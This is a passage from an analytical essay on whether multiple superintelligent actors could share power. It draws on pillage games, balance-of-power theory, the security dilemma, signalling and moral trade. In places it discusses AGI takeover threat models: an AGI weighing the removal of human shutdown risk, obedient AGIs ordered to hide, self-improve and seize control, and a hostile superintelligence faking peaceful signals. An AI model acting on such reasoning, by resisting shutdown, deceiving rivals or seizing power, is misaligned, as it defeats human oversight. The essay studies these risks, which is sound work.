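The division into a half and two quarters survives because the players look ahead. The richest player could rob one of the others if the third stood by. But the third would then face a player with three-quarters of the wealth and would soon lose everything, so it joins in defending the victim. Together the two have exactly as much wealth as the richest player, which is enough to stop it.

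Powers of 3, 4 and 5 are no longer safe under these rules. The 4 and the 5 can take the 3's power and divide it so that each ends up with 6. Neither can then overpower the other, which removes the fear that protected the 3 in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Stability therefore depends heavily on whether power can be transferred. Computing hardware, energy and raw materials can be, so superintelligent actors might be closer to Jordan's players than to the members of a junta. Skill at using these resources may be harder to transfer, unless the actors can copy it.

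Such a balance is fragile. If one of two equal players gained a thousandth of the total wealth, it could take everything. Jordan later judged, in *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009), that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient division. But he showed that another solution concept, the "legitimate set", can support them all for many kinds of power.

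Changing the rules can also leave the players with several possible balances, or with none that treats them alike. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (Mackenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) gives one player enough built-in strength to rob three others combined, except at four divisions of wealth where the three exactly match it. This game has two stable sets, so knowing every player's strength would not tell us which balance to expect. In *Stable sets in majority pillage games* (Jordan and Obadia, 2015), the larger group wins and wealth matters only when groups are equal in size. No stable set then treats the players alike if their number is even and at least four.

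Jung models distance by placing the players in separate regions and letting them combine forces only when they meet in one. With four players and two regions, no stable set exists. But when the players can foresee a whole series of robberies, the stable divisions of wealth are the same as they would be without distance, so distance adds no protection. Travel takes only one move in his model, however, and a longer journey that gave the victims warning might make a difference.

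### Survival and the number of powers

Political scientists call mutual restraint of this kind the balance of power. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability that it might preserve, and conclude that both are possible. Power-sharing needs only the first kind, in which no state risks losing its sovereignty. In the second kind, wealth and power shift between states only because some economies do better than others.

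States may accept losses to survive. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assumed that leaders want more resources but temper this desire with concern for their countries' survival. As an illustration, suppose that states A, B and C have resources of 3, 4 and 5, and that an attack succeeds only if the attackers hold more than half of the total. B and C are about to seize A's resources. A can save itself by giving 1 to C, which then has 6, exactly half. No attack can now succeed without C, and neither A nor B will join C in one, because any further gain would let C take everything. A loses a third of its resources but survives. C gets the same 6 it would have had if it and B had divided A's resources and ended up equal.

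A gift can even leave the giver better off. *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (2026) describes two players who face a common adversary in separate contests. One player gives resources to the other, and the adversary then decides how to divide its forces between the two contests. In some cases both players gain, because the gift changes where the adversary sends its forces.

Scholars have long disputed whether two great powers are safer than several. Kenneth Waltz argued that two are safer because each knows whom to watch, and neither depends on allies that might desert it or drag it into a war. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 for a larger number, because states then have more opportunities to deal with one another, and those dealings cut across any single rivalry. Each state also has less attention to spare for any one rival. With six powers, it can give each rival only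 a fifth of its attention on average, rather than all of it as with two.

The argument from attention would be weak for superintelligent actors that could copy themselves and watch everyone at once. The same ability would reduce the miscalculations that worried Waltz. But the number of pairs that could fight would still grow quickly, from one among two actors to fifteen among six. If each pair had an independent 0.1% risk of war every year, the yearly risk of at least one war among six actors would be about 1.5%. Third parties might lower that risk by restraining the two sides, or raise it by joining in.

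Acemoglu and colleagues' unstable pairs seem to contradict Waltz. The main difference is that in their model the stronger partner is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union, the two powers Waltz had in mind, both had reason to expect a ruinous war.

### Equality, preponderance and a matching share

A separate dispute concerns relative strength. Writers such as Hans Morgenthau and John Mearsheimer held that peace is safest when power is evenly divided, because nobody can then demand too much. A. F. K. Organski and Geoffrey Blainey thought it safer for one side to be much stronger, since the weaker side would not dare to fight and the stronger would not need to. Arnold Wolfers warned against trusting even a well-intentioned superpower, preferring a balance to "the hegemony even of those deemed peace-loving at the time".

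The studies reviewed in Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) had mixed results. Some found equal power safer, others found preponderance safer, one found equality safer in the nineteenth century but not in the twentieth, and others found no significant relationship. More recently, Lemke found that equal power and dissatisfaction with the existing order were both associated with war in Africa, the Far East, the Middle East and South America, though to different degrees.

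Powell explained why there is no simple answer to how relative strength affects the risk of war. As one side grows stronger, the other becomes more willing to accept any given demand, which makes war less likely. But the stronger side also demands more, which makes war more likely. To compare these effects, he modelled two states that take turns proposing a division of territory and can attack at any point. Both know the odds of victory, but neither knows how heavily the other would weigh the losses from a war.

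Suppose A would win with probability *p* and now has a share *q* of the territory. A wants to fight only if *p* minus its cost of war is greater than *q*. If B is content with the existing division but thinks that A may not be, B has to decide how much to offer. A generous offer makes war less likely but costs B more territory, so B often offers less than would be certain to satisfy A and accepts some risk. When each side thinks the other's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, the probability of war is

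|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

as long as the gap between *p* and *q* is at most one half. For larger gaps it stays at 1/4.

War is therefore least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power, so equal shares are safest only between equal powers. If A has a 90% chance of winning and 90% of the territory, neither side expects to gain from war. If they each have half the territory instead, the probability of war is 0.4 − 0.16, or 24%. Powell showed that a close match also prevents war under other beliefs about costs, provided the states do not like gambling. He suggested that earlier studies might have disagreed partly because they did not account for the existing division of benefits.

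His result is limited to a model with only two states, whose relative power is fixed and whose territory does not make them stronger. It also depends on how the states bargain. Fearon had found that relative power made no difference to the risk of war when one side made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Powell's and Jordan's models also differ in how much a small advantage matters. Suppose two actors have 51% and 49% of the wealth, and wealth determines power. In Powell's model, the richer actor would win a war 51% of the time, so its share already matches its power and it has no reason to fight. In Jordan's, it would win every time, so it takes the other's wealth. Whether a slightly stronger superintelligence could be sure of winning may therefore matter more than whether power is roughly equal.

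### Why a benevolent actor might want more

All these models assume that each actor wants a larger share of control. A benevolent actor with no use for luxury or glory might still want more, because it trusts its own values more than anyone else's. If its value overlap with all the others is *v*, each unit of control it takes from them is worth 1 − *v* to it.

When actors can take control without losses, only complete overlap, a *v* of 1, removes the motive to do so. An actor with a *v* of 0.9 gains less from each expulsion than a selfish one, but it still gains and ranks the possible outcomes in the same order, so the same coalitions form and Jordan's stable set is unchanged.

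Losses from carrying out an expulsion make a large difference. In the earlier example, four members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. If they would otherwise share control in proportion to their power, expelling the strongest would raise the weakest member's share from about 14% to 25%. If each participant loses 0.05 in the expulsion, the weakest member refuses to take part once its *v* is above 0.56. The other two have no majority without it, so one member's goodwill is enough to protect the strongest.

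But goodwill can also remove a weak actor's protection. Consider three actors with powers of 2, 10 and 11. Suppose each of the others would lose only 0.01 by expelling the 2, while the 11 would lose 0.2 by expelling the 10. If all three are selfish, the 2 is safe. The 10 will not help to expel it, because the 11 would expel the 10 next. Once *v* passes 0.58, the 11 no longer finds it worthwhile to expel the 10, so the 10 can safely join the 11 in expelling the 2, and they do so to gain slightly larger shares. When *v* passes about 0.76, the 10's gain becomes too small to justify even the 0.01 loss.

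Some actors' values may also overlap more than others'. If the actors with strengths 3 and 4 in the original trio come to have the same values, they can expel the actor with strength 5, and neither will have a reason to turn on the other afterwards. A stable trio can therefore break up because the values of two members have converged. Actors with the same values should be counted as one power, so these two count as a single power with strength 7.

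Powell's main result survives any amount of overlap. If *v* is the same for both sides and his other assumptions stay as they were, the gap between *p* and *q* in his formula shrinks to 1 − *v* times its size. The probability of war then changes like this:

| A's chance of winning | A's present share | War if *v* = 0 | War if *v* = 0.5 | War if *v* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
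| 0.7 | 0.5 | 16% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 24% | 16% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Matching shares to power is still safest, but a mismatch matters much less when overlap is high. Some risk remains in the last column only because an actor's cost of fighting might be almost zero. If fighting always cost each side at least 0.05, there would be no risk of war in any row at a *v* of 0.9.

A benevolent actor might also want less than the whole world because it doubts its own values. Suppose the 5 has expelled the 3 and now shares control with the 4, holding 5/9 to the 4's 4/9. Its *v* is 0.9, so taking everything would gain it 0.1 × 4/9, or about 0.044. But suppose it also sees some safety in not relying on one set of values, worth 0.2 × *s* × (1 − *s*) when its share is *s*. At 5/9 that safety is worth about 0.049, and the 5 would lose all of it by ruling alone. The loss would exceed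 the gain, so the 5 keeps its weaker partner, which it could expel without a fight and would expel if it had no such doubt.

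## Fear and first strikes between peaceful actors

An actor that would rather share the world than rule it may still attack a partner if it expects the partner to attack first. Each actor knows its own intentions but has to guess the other's, so fear can start a war even when both would prefer to share power.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) explains that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, but states can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, and any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, the British Foreign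 Secretary complained that it could open the way to an invasion of Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would threaten Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but notes that Germany's trade and colonies were vulnerable to the British navy in any quarrel.

Superintelligent actors would have the same difficulty. One that feared for its survival might copy itself to distant computers, stockpile energy and study how to disable its rivals, if only to learn how they might disable it. An actor preparing to attack would do all of this too.

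Jervis compares the situation to Rousseau's stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a poorer meal and ruins the hunt for the rest. Everyone prefers venison, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will chase the rabbit. If he voices this doubt, he gives the others reason to doubt him.

### How sure an actor has to be

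Imagine two actors who must each choose between restraint and attack without seeing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 10. An actor that strikes an unready rival gets 8 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 4. Let *q* be the probability, in one actor's estimation, that the other will hold back. Restraint is then worth 10*q* to it, and attack is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so restraint is at least as good when

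10*q* ≥ 4 + 4*q*, or *q* ≥ 2/3.

Both actors prefer peace to any other outcome, but either will attack if it is only 60% sure that the other won't. Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each actor expects the other to do.

The first-strike advantage is the gain from attacking before the other side does. If surprise leaves more of the world intact, so that striking an unready rival is worth 9.5 instead of 8, the threshold rises to 8/9, or 89%. Peace is still the best outcome for both, but each must now trust the other far more. If such a strike were worth more than 10, an actor would attack even a rival it knew to be harmless. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and only the threat of later punishment could keep the peace.

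Goodwill lowers the threshold because losing to a decent actor is less bad. If value overlap is *v*, the victim of a strike gets 8*v* instead of 0. If each side is equally likely to win when both attack, mutual attack is worth 4 + 4*v*. Even if peace is still worth only 10, the threshold falls from 67% to 50% at *v* = 0.5 and to 17% at *v* = 0.9. It reaches zero only when the two actors' values coincide. Jervis makes a similar point about states, which fear losing sovereignty less when the winner has a compatible ideology.

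He thinks the fear of being exploited is the strongest force behind the security dilemma. States that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do before responding. After 1815, Britain, as an island, could take a relaxed view of disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to interfere in its neighbours' politics. This may be part of why the two disagreed about how tightly the Concert of Europe should regulate disputes.

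A superintelligence might protect itself with backup copies that could retaliate after a strike. If, with these backups, attacking an unready rival yielded only 5 and still left the victim with 2, restraint would be better for any *q* above 2/7, or 29%. But a reserve that can retaliate can usually attack as well. Jervis would prefer actors that can withstand a betrayal but can't threaten anyone, and that would still lose a lot if cooperation ended.

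### How a small suspicion spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that a 1% chance that the other side is truly aggressive may be harmful, even though it looks harmless with a threshold of two-thirds. In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. A player who doesn't build loses *d* if the other does. Building costs *c*, which differs between players and is known only to the player concerned, and being the only one to build brings a small gain, *μ*. A player with a cost below *μ* is truly aggressive and builds whatever the other does. All other players would prefer that nobody built.

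Suppose *d* is 1, *μ* is 0.01, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. About 1.1% of players are then truly aggressive. A player with a slightly higher cost would leave a harmless rival alone, but the 1.1% chance of facing an aggressor makes it build if its cost is below 0.021. Now 2.3% of players build, which frightens others with slightly higher costs into building, and the share rises to 3.7%. After ten such rounds of reasoning the share is 21%, and after 24 it is 100%. An arms race is then the only equilibrium, although in nearly 98% of pairings both players would have preferred to avoid one.

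The spiral leads every player to build when *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* at every cost level, where *F*(*c*) is the share of players whose cost is *c* or less. This means each player must face enough slightly more warlike players to make arming worthwhile. A gap in the range of costs stops the spiral. For example, if 1.1% of players were truly aggressive and everyone else had a cost above 0.021, nobody else would build. The spiral also requires each side to be unsure of the other's costs, so it cannot start if everyone knows one player's costs.

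It is hard to say whether well-intentioned superintelligences would leave such a gap. Most might be very reluctant to attack, but an actor's reluctance depends partly on how highly it values the world its rival would run, and actors with different ideas of the good could differ widely on that. More intelligence would not help. Baliga and Sjöström's players understand the situation perfectly and still build, whereas Jervis suspected that such spirals come from failing to understand them. Players who stopped after three rounds of reasoning would be much safer, since only about 5% of them would build.

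Talking first can help even though nothing obliges anyone to tell the truth. Every player wants its rival to stay unarmed and would say whatever achieves that, but Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which different kinds of player send different messages. Peaceful players send a friendly message, and so do the most aggressive, who hope to catch a peaceful rival unarmed. Those in between care most about matching what the other side does, and they send a hostile message because it lets them predict what that will be. If both players send hostile messages, neither arms, and if only one does, both arm. Two friendly messages usually lead to peace, because the players in between have identified themselves and their absence from the friendly group stops the spiral.

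With the numbers above, their equations give about a 58% chance that neither side builds, compared with zero without talk. If only one player in 9,000 were truly aggressive, the chance would be about 93%. The remaining risk comes mostly from aggressive players who pose as friends and from peaceful players who meet them. In another equilibrium, neither player believes what the other says, so talk changes nothing.

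Baliga and Sjöström apply their result to wars as well as arms races, but only where the first-strike advantage is small. An actor that would attack even a peaceful rival has to be deterred, and talking won't deter it. Talking also can't fix a faulty warning system that might lead one side to mistake a false alarm for an attack.

### One actor with a motive

A suspected aggressor may also be real. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. It conjectures that if any one of several AGIs would lose nothing by seizing power, it could destabilise the whole system, because the first attack would force others to react and draw them in one after another. The paper does not prove this and leaves the analysis of several AGIs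 to future work.

Part of the conjecture is almost true by definition. If one actor would gain by attacking while all the others hold back, universal restraint is not an equilibrium. The claim that the conflict would spread is doubtful, because the others might contain the attacker. Saklakov's main model has one AGI and one human authority, and any takeover the AGI attempts always succeeds. Among several powers, whether a takeover is worth attempting depends on how well the others can resist. In the trio with powers of 3, 4 and 5 from the previous section, each member might like to rule alone, but none is strong enough to try.

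The same model shows how fear can supply a motive. Its AGI receives a payoff of 1 in every period, has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1% chance per period that humans will shut it down for good. It would give up as much as 49 periods' payoffs to remove that risk. A well-intentioned actor that feared removal by its rivals would make the same calculation, but it would also put some value, *v*, on each period of the world the rivals ran without it. At *v* = 0.9 it would give up only about four periods' payoffs for safety, and above 0.98 it would give up nothing.

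Saklakov shows that an aligned AGI, one whose goals fit human interests, never attacks humans, but the result assumes that it would lose more by attacking them than it could ever gain. No similar assumption covers attacks on other AGIs, and Saklakov warns that two aligned systems might fight over slightly different goals or scarce resources.

### How peaceful actors could recognise one another

Some political scientists think the security dilemma has an answer. Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that if states knew one another's intentions, only those with truly incompatible goals would compete. Andrew Kydd argued in 1997 that states can often learn each other's intentions. A state that wants only security can cut its forces, or commit itself to a peaceful ideology in front of citizens who would punish it for breaking its word. A state planning conquest would lose more by doing these things,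 because it would be giving up conquests it wants.

A signal is informative to the extent that a peaceful actor is more likely to send it than an aggressive one. If both would send a friendly greeting, the listener learns nothing from it. Suppose an actor thinks its rival is as likely to be aggressive as peaceful, and expects peaceful rivals to hold back and aggressive ones to attack. To reach the 67% threshold, it needs a signal that peaceful actors are twice as likely to send as aggressive ones, and to reach 89%, it needs one they are eight times as likely to send.

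Kydd later worked out when such signals exist, and *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains and tests his model. In it, two actors deal with each other twice, and the stakes can differ between rounds. Peaceful actors like mutual cooperation best, while hostile ones would rather exploit a cooperator. If the first round matters too little, a hostile actor cooperates in it to win trust and then betrays its partner in the second. If it matters too much, even a peaceful actor won't risk cooperating. Between these limits, only peaceful actors cooperate in the first round, so they can safely trust each other afterwards.

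Suppose a peaceful actor gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other side, while a hostile actor gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting. Either gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if the other exploits it. Let *t* be the initial probability that the other side is peaceful. If *t* is below one half, first-round cooperation distinguishes peaceful actors from hostile ones when the first-round stakes are between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) times the second-round stakes. This range narrows as *t* falls. It runs from two-thirds to twice the second-round stakes when *t* is one third, from 20% to 25% of them when *t* is 10%, and from 2% to 2.04% when *t* is 1%.

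Kydd concluded that genuine security seekers can always find a way to reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at first. In his model, some range of reassurances always works, but when trust is very low, the actors would have to know each other's doubts almost exactly to choose one within that range. Reassurance would be easier if they started before trust had fallen so far.

Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, almost all students, who played for money. As predicted, pairs of peaceful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first round had middling stakes. Of the players who cooperated in the first round, fewer than 60% were peaceful when its stakes were lowest, compared with nearly 85% when they were highest. But players trusted one another much less than the model predicts. When each player had only a one-third chance of being peaceful, pairs who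 were both peaceful failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Superintelligent actors might not share these players' biases, though they would have far more to lose from a mistake.

A superintelligence could certainly imitate a peaceful actor's words and manner, and could probably work out which test its rivals were about to set. But a good signal of peaceful intentions requires a real sacrifice, which it could avoid only by secretly keeping what it claimed to have given up. The greater worry is that a hostile superintelligence might be patient enough to make the sacrifice. In Kydd's model, a hostile actor passes any test that requires it to give up less than it expects to gain from betrayal later. If the eventual prize is permanent control of the world, a patient aggressor might behave well for centuries and pass almost any test. Baliga and Sjöström give a human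 example from 1935, when Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one, with no intention of keeping to it.

The most convincing signals therefore make a later attack harder even if the sender turns out to be hostile. An actor might irreversibly destroy its weapons or place something it depends on under a rival's control. But this exposes a peaceful actor to attack by a hostile one, so two nervous actors would do better to disarm in small steps, each waiting for the other to match its last step before taking the next. They might also inspect each other's code, if inspection could prove what an actor intends.

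A state's preferences may also change in response to how another state treats it. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling and the security dilemma* models this possibility. In the model, a peaceful state has a reason to keep cooperating even after an unfriendly reply, because doing so might make the other state friendlier. Two peaceful states can still come into conflict in this model.

### Obedient machines in many hands

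The blog post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* is much gloomier. It expects the first AGIs to obey orders, partly because the people in charge like power and partly because obedience looks easier to build than good values. More and more people will own an AGI unless the first owners stop everyone else from building one, which would be difficult and might lead to nuclear war. Each AGI will be able to redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to do it again. Sooner or later somebody will tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. Whoever does this first will probably win, since explosions are easier to set off than to stop, and owners who know this have a reason to hurry.

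The post calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no second round. That fits owners who would rather rule than share. Owners who mean well are in a stag hunt instead, but peace is also harder for them to keep as the number of rivals grows. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the game above, each rival has an independent 99% chance of holding back, and an attack by any one of them is as bad as an attack by the single rival in that game. With a threshold of 67%, a peaceful actor holds back when it has up to 40 rivals. With 41, the chance that all of them hold back falls below the threshold, and it prefers to attack. If the threshold is 89%, it holds back only with 11 or fewer.

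The author considers several replies. A few owners with similar values could act together to stop further AGIs from being built. The world has so far survived nuclear weapons, a somewhat similar case, though only nine countries have them. A coalition of AGIs could watch everyone for signs of an attack, perhaps using encryption to protect privacy. And people who see the danger coming may work harder to avoid it. The author still concludes that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might survive for a while, but not indefinitely unless they find better ways to coordinate than humans have.

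I doubt that the argument is as strong for the actors considered here. It depends on somebody eventually giving a vicious order to a machine that cannot refuse, whereas a well-intentioned superintelligence could refuse. It also works only if an attacker can hide a large industrial build-up from rivals as capable as itself, and if none of them can retaliate afterwards. Settling distant places or hardening computers and hospitals against attack would make retaliation more feasible. The point about numbers still holds, because each additional actor might have bad intentions or be frightened enough to strike first.

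### Ted Chiang's "Understand"

In Ted Chiang's story "Understand" (1991), two superintelligent men fight even though there are only two of them and they understand each other extremely well. Leon Greco becomes vastly more intelligent after he nearly drowns and is given an experimental hormone. He then discovers a second enhanced man, Reynolds, who announces himself by making five of Greco's shares fall at once, in companies whose initials can be rearranged to spell "Greco".

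Greco wants to understand everything, including his own mind. He doesn't want to hurt anybody, but ordinary people hardly interest him. His brain cannot support the self-knowledge he wants, so he plans to release startling inventions that will lead society to develop the technology he needs. Reynolds wants to improve the world. He intends to guide humanity, enhance a few helpers and deal with any who become a threat. Greco concedes that Reynolds would judge people's affairs well and is not a tyrant. By the definition used here, Reynolds is well-intentioned and Greco is closer to indifferent.

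*Notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* describes a meeting between Greco and Reynolds at Reynolds's flat in Philadelphia. Each conveys a major discovery to the other in a few words, and they agree to share their findings even as they prepare to fight. They have already dismissed obvious ways of killing each other, such as poison on a doorknob, because each foresaw that the other would expect them. Either can win only with preparations that the other has failed to predict. Greco tries to burst the blood vessels in Reynolds's brain, but Reynolds works out a defence within a second. Reynolds then destroys Greco's mind with a command, "Understand", whose meaning Greco pieces together from clues that Reynolds planted earlier.

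Their aims conflict less than they seem to. Greco's inventions would disrupt the society Reynolds hopes to guide, but Greco wants knowledge and doesn't care about the inventions themselves. Reynolds could have helped him build the technology in private, in return for a promise to leave the rest of the world alone. Reynolds could then have worked on improving the world, and this division by function would have left them little to dispute.

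Greco and Reynolds have no way to make such a deal safe. Greco cannot show that he will remain content once he is far more intelligent, so Reynolds has the same reason to strike early that any power has against a rising rival. Each man also has only one body and one brain, so whoever trusts wrongly dies and cannot punish the betrayal. In the game above, the victim gets 0, and neither man has any reason to be two-thirds sure he can trust the other. If each had kept a backup of his mind where the other could not reach it, they could have tried the deal and survived if it failed.

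## Disagreement about values and fair shares

Suppose two benevolent actors each know that the other is honest and will not strike first. The danger that trapped Greco and Reynolds is gone, but the actors may still disagree about what a good world contains and how much of the world each should run.

How much such disagreement matters depends on the overlap between the actors' values, *v*. When *v* is high, an actor may prefer surrender to war. Well-intentioned actors can still have a low *v*, and when it is near zero, they bargain as selfish actors do.

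### How small differences could grow

Value fragility is the claim that a future shaped very intensely by one actor's values will usually be worth little to anyone whose values differ even slightly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, originally argued that if a superintelligent machine's values are slightly wrong, the future it builds may contain almost nothing that people care about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning should apply to any two agents, including two humans.

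Actors with limited power often want the same things for different reasons. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want people to be healthy. With enough power, each could aim directly at what they ultimately value. The first might fill their world with uniformly blissful beings who hardly want anything, and the second would find little to value there. This example comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of advanced AI.

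One reply is that values that are close everywhere cannot lead to worlds that are far apart. Suppose A and B score every possible world from 0 to 1, and their scores never differ by more than 0.05. B scores A's favourite world at most 0.05 lower than A does. A scores that world at least as high as B's favourite, which A scores at most 0.05 lower than B does. B therefore loses at most 0.1 if A gets its way. If B scores its favourite world at 1, *v* is at least 0.9.

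Fragility requires a large disagreement about some possible world, and an actor with the power and the wish to build it. That could easily happen, since two actors might agree about every world that has ever existed and disagree completely about minds and experiences that nobody has created yet. But actors can agree well enough in new cases without having identical values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares AI motives with image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make and may still be reliable enough on unfamiliar pictures. The essay also, however, calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power.

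*Review of 'But exactly how complex and fragile?'* objects to the question of whether value is fragile because it hides assumptions about the system's dynamics. In a shared world, much depends on who can act on a difference in values, and how far. An actor that sees no value in anything its partner builds (*v* = 0) still has its own half, which is worth 0.5 to it. Outsiders may gain nothing from such a division. If a hundred powers each perfect a region according to their own values, an outsider may see a hundred worthless regions instead of one. Carlsmith looked for a strong reason to think that having several powers would solve this problem and did not find one.

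Some kinds of value are much less fragile. An actor that mainly wants the world to be free of suffering would be content with almost any world that lacks it, even one built by others who would hate to live under that actor's rule. Another actor might value, for its own sake, others running their part of the world in their own way. Carlsmith adds that an actor can make others' values part of its own by caring to some extent whether they get what they would want after reflection.

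### Whether reflection would bring agreement

Forethought accepts that superintelligent actors could settle some moral disagreements by working out who is right, but doubts that they would settle most of them this way. They could correct one another's factual errors and faulty reasoning, which may lie behind many moral disputes, and reflect for the equivalent of millions of years of human thought. But people have done very little moral reflection so far, and small differences in how they reflect could lead to very different views after much more of it. Similarly, walkers who leave one spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

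The essay then considers whether there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that actors would not be moved to act on them, or would prefer not to learn them. If there are none, actors who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Even if two actors both came to believe that only pleasure matters, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

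This is a good argument against expecting complete agreement, but peace requires only enough overlap. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume, from an earlier essay, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value possible. Anyone who thinks many different futures would be nearly as good as the best will worry less about the remaining disagreements.

Those disagreements could still be about very large matters. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes two groups who both want to prevent catastrophes from AI. One thinks a great future must have recognisably human values, and that a world run by AI successors might lack what people care about, even with a great deal of moral reflection. The other thinks a great future must be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different beings in charge. The two groups could work together until the danger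 had passed and then find that they wanted opposite futures.

### Trading across moral differences

Disagreement can also make deals possible. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

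Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to send the money to Oxfam. The deal can still work if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each then sees the original plan as a net gift of $500 to their cause, and prefers giving $2,000 to Oxfam as long as a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their cause. Superintelligent actors that spent a tenth of their resources obstructing each other could likewise agree to redirect those resources to something they both value, on a much larger scale.

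The gains are greatest when one side is easy to satisfy. Suppose A's satisfaction rises in proportion to its share of the world, while B gets 99% of what it could ever want from the first 1%. If A gives B that 1%, each has 99% of its ideal. Forethought imagines a deal of this kind in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, get every other galaxy within reach. Actors might also find a hybrid of their values that suits both. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, a world of blissful, wise people might give each 90% of its ideal, while splitting the world equally would give each only 50%.

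Trade helps much less when both sides' satisfaction rises in proportion to resources and each side has very particular ideas about how best to use them. Similar aims can even make matters worse. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods. They can't find an activity that serves both gods, though either could probably make a good deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. So two actors may have a low *v* even if they describe their values in nearly the same words.

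Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, and he distinguishes two problems. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, and also that he would not have given up meat anyway. Superintelligent actors might solve the first problem by inspection. The second is harder because it concerns what a partner would have done without the agreement, which even the partner may not know. Ord adds that an actor that thinks lying and promise-breaking are always wrong would be easier to trust than one that judges acts only by their results.

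Paying people to behave well can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone with no concern for animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord is not very worried, because people would stop making such offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good.

### Threats between people who mean well

That answer does not cover threats, which can succeed even if the victim never offers anything. In Forethought's example, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

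A well-intentioned actor could still make such a threat. By her own values, Alice would be hurting nobody who matters, and she might spend what she extorts on curing diseases. An actor is most tempted to make this kind of threat when it and its target disagree about whose suffering counts, because it can then carry out the threat without sacrificing anything it values.

A few executed threats could do great damage. Suppose an actor gives bad outcomes ten times the weight of equally large good ones. If others use one eleventh of the world's resources to carry out threats against its values, they cancel all the good from the other ten elevenths. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that if something reliably prevented threats, trade could bring holders of most moral views close to their ideal, except those who always want more resources. If nothing does, holders of many views could lose most of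 what they value, and the actors least willing to make threats might lose most of their resources to the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse have not studied the subject closely, and they note that others have published little on it, partly because writing about threats can make them more likely. They also doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that prevented such threats.

Another danger of joint decision-making is that a majority of powers could forbid what a minority values most, simply because it means little to the majority. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* illustrates this with drug laws. Most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelics, which someone who values only pleasure might regard as the best goods money can buy.

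On balance, these arguments made MacAskill more hopeful. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be, and now puts it at 5% to 10%.

### What counts as a fair division

Suppose A and B reject threats and want only their fair share. They still have to decide what is fair. Let *x* be A's share of the world and 1 − *x* be B's. A's utility is *x*, while B's is the square root of 1 − *x*, so a quarter of the world gives B half its maximum utility. If they fail to agree, each gets nothing.

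John Nash proposed in 1950 that they should choose the division with the largest product of gains, where a side's gain is its utility from the deal minus its utility if the talks fail. Here that product is *x*√(1 − *x*), which is greatest when 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so A gets two-thirds. Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each side should get the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Each side could gain at most 1, so the rule requires *x* = √(1 − *x*), which gives A 0.618. The table adds two other simple rules.

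| Rule | A's share | B's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility (utilitarian) | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
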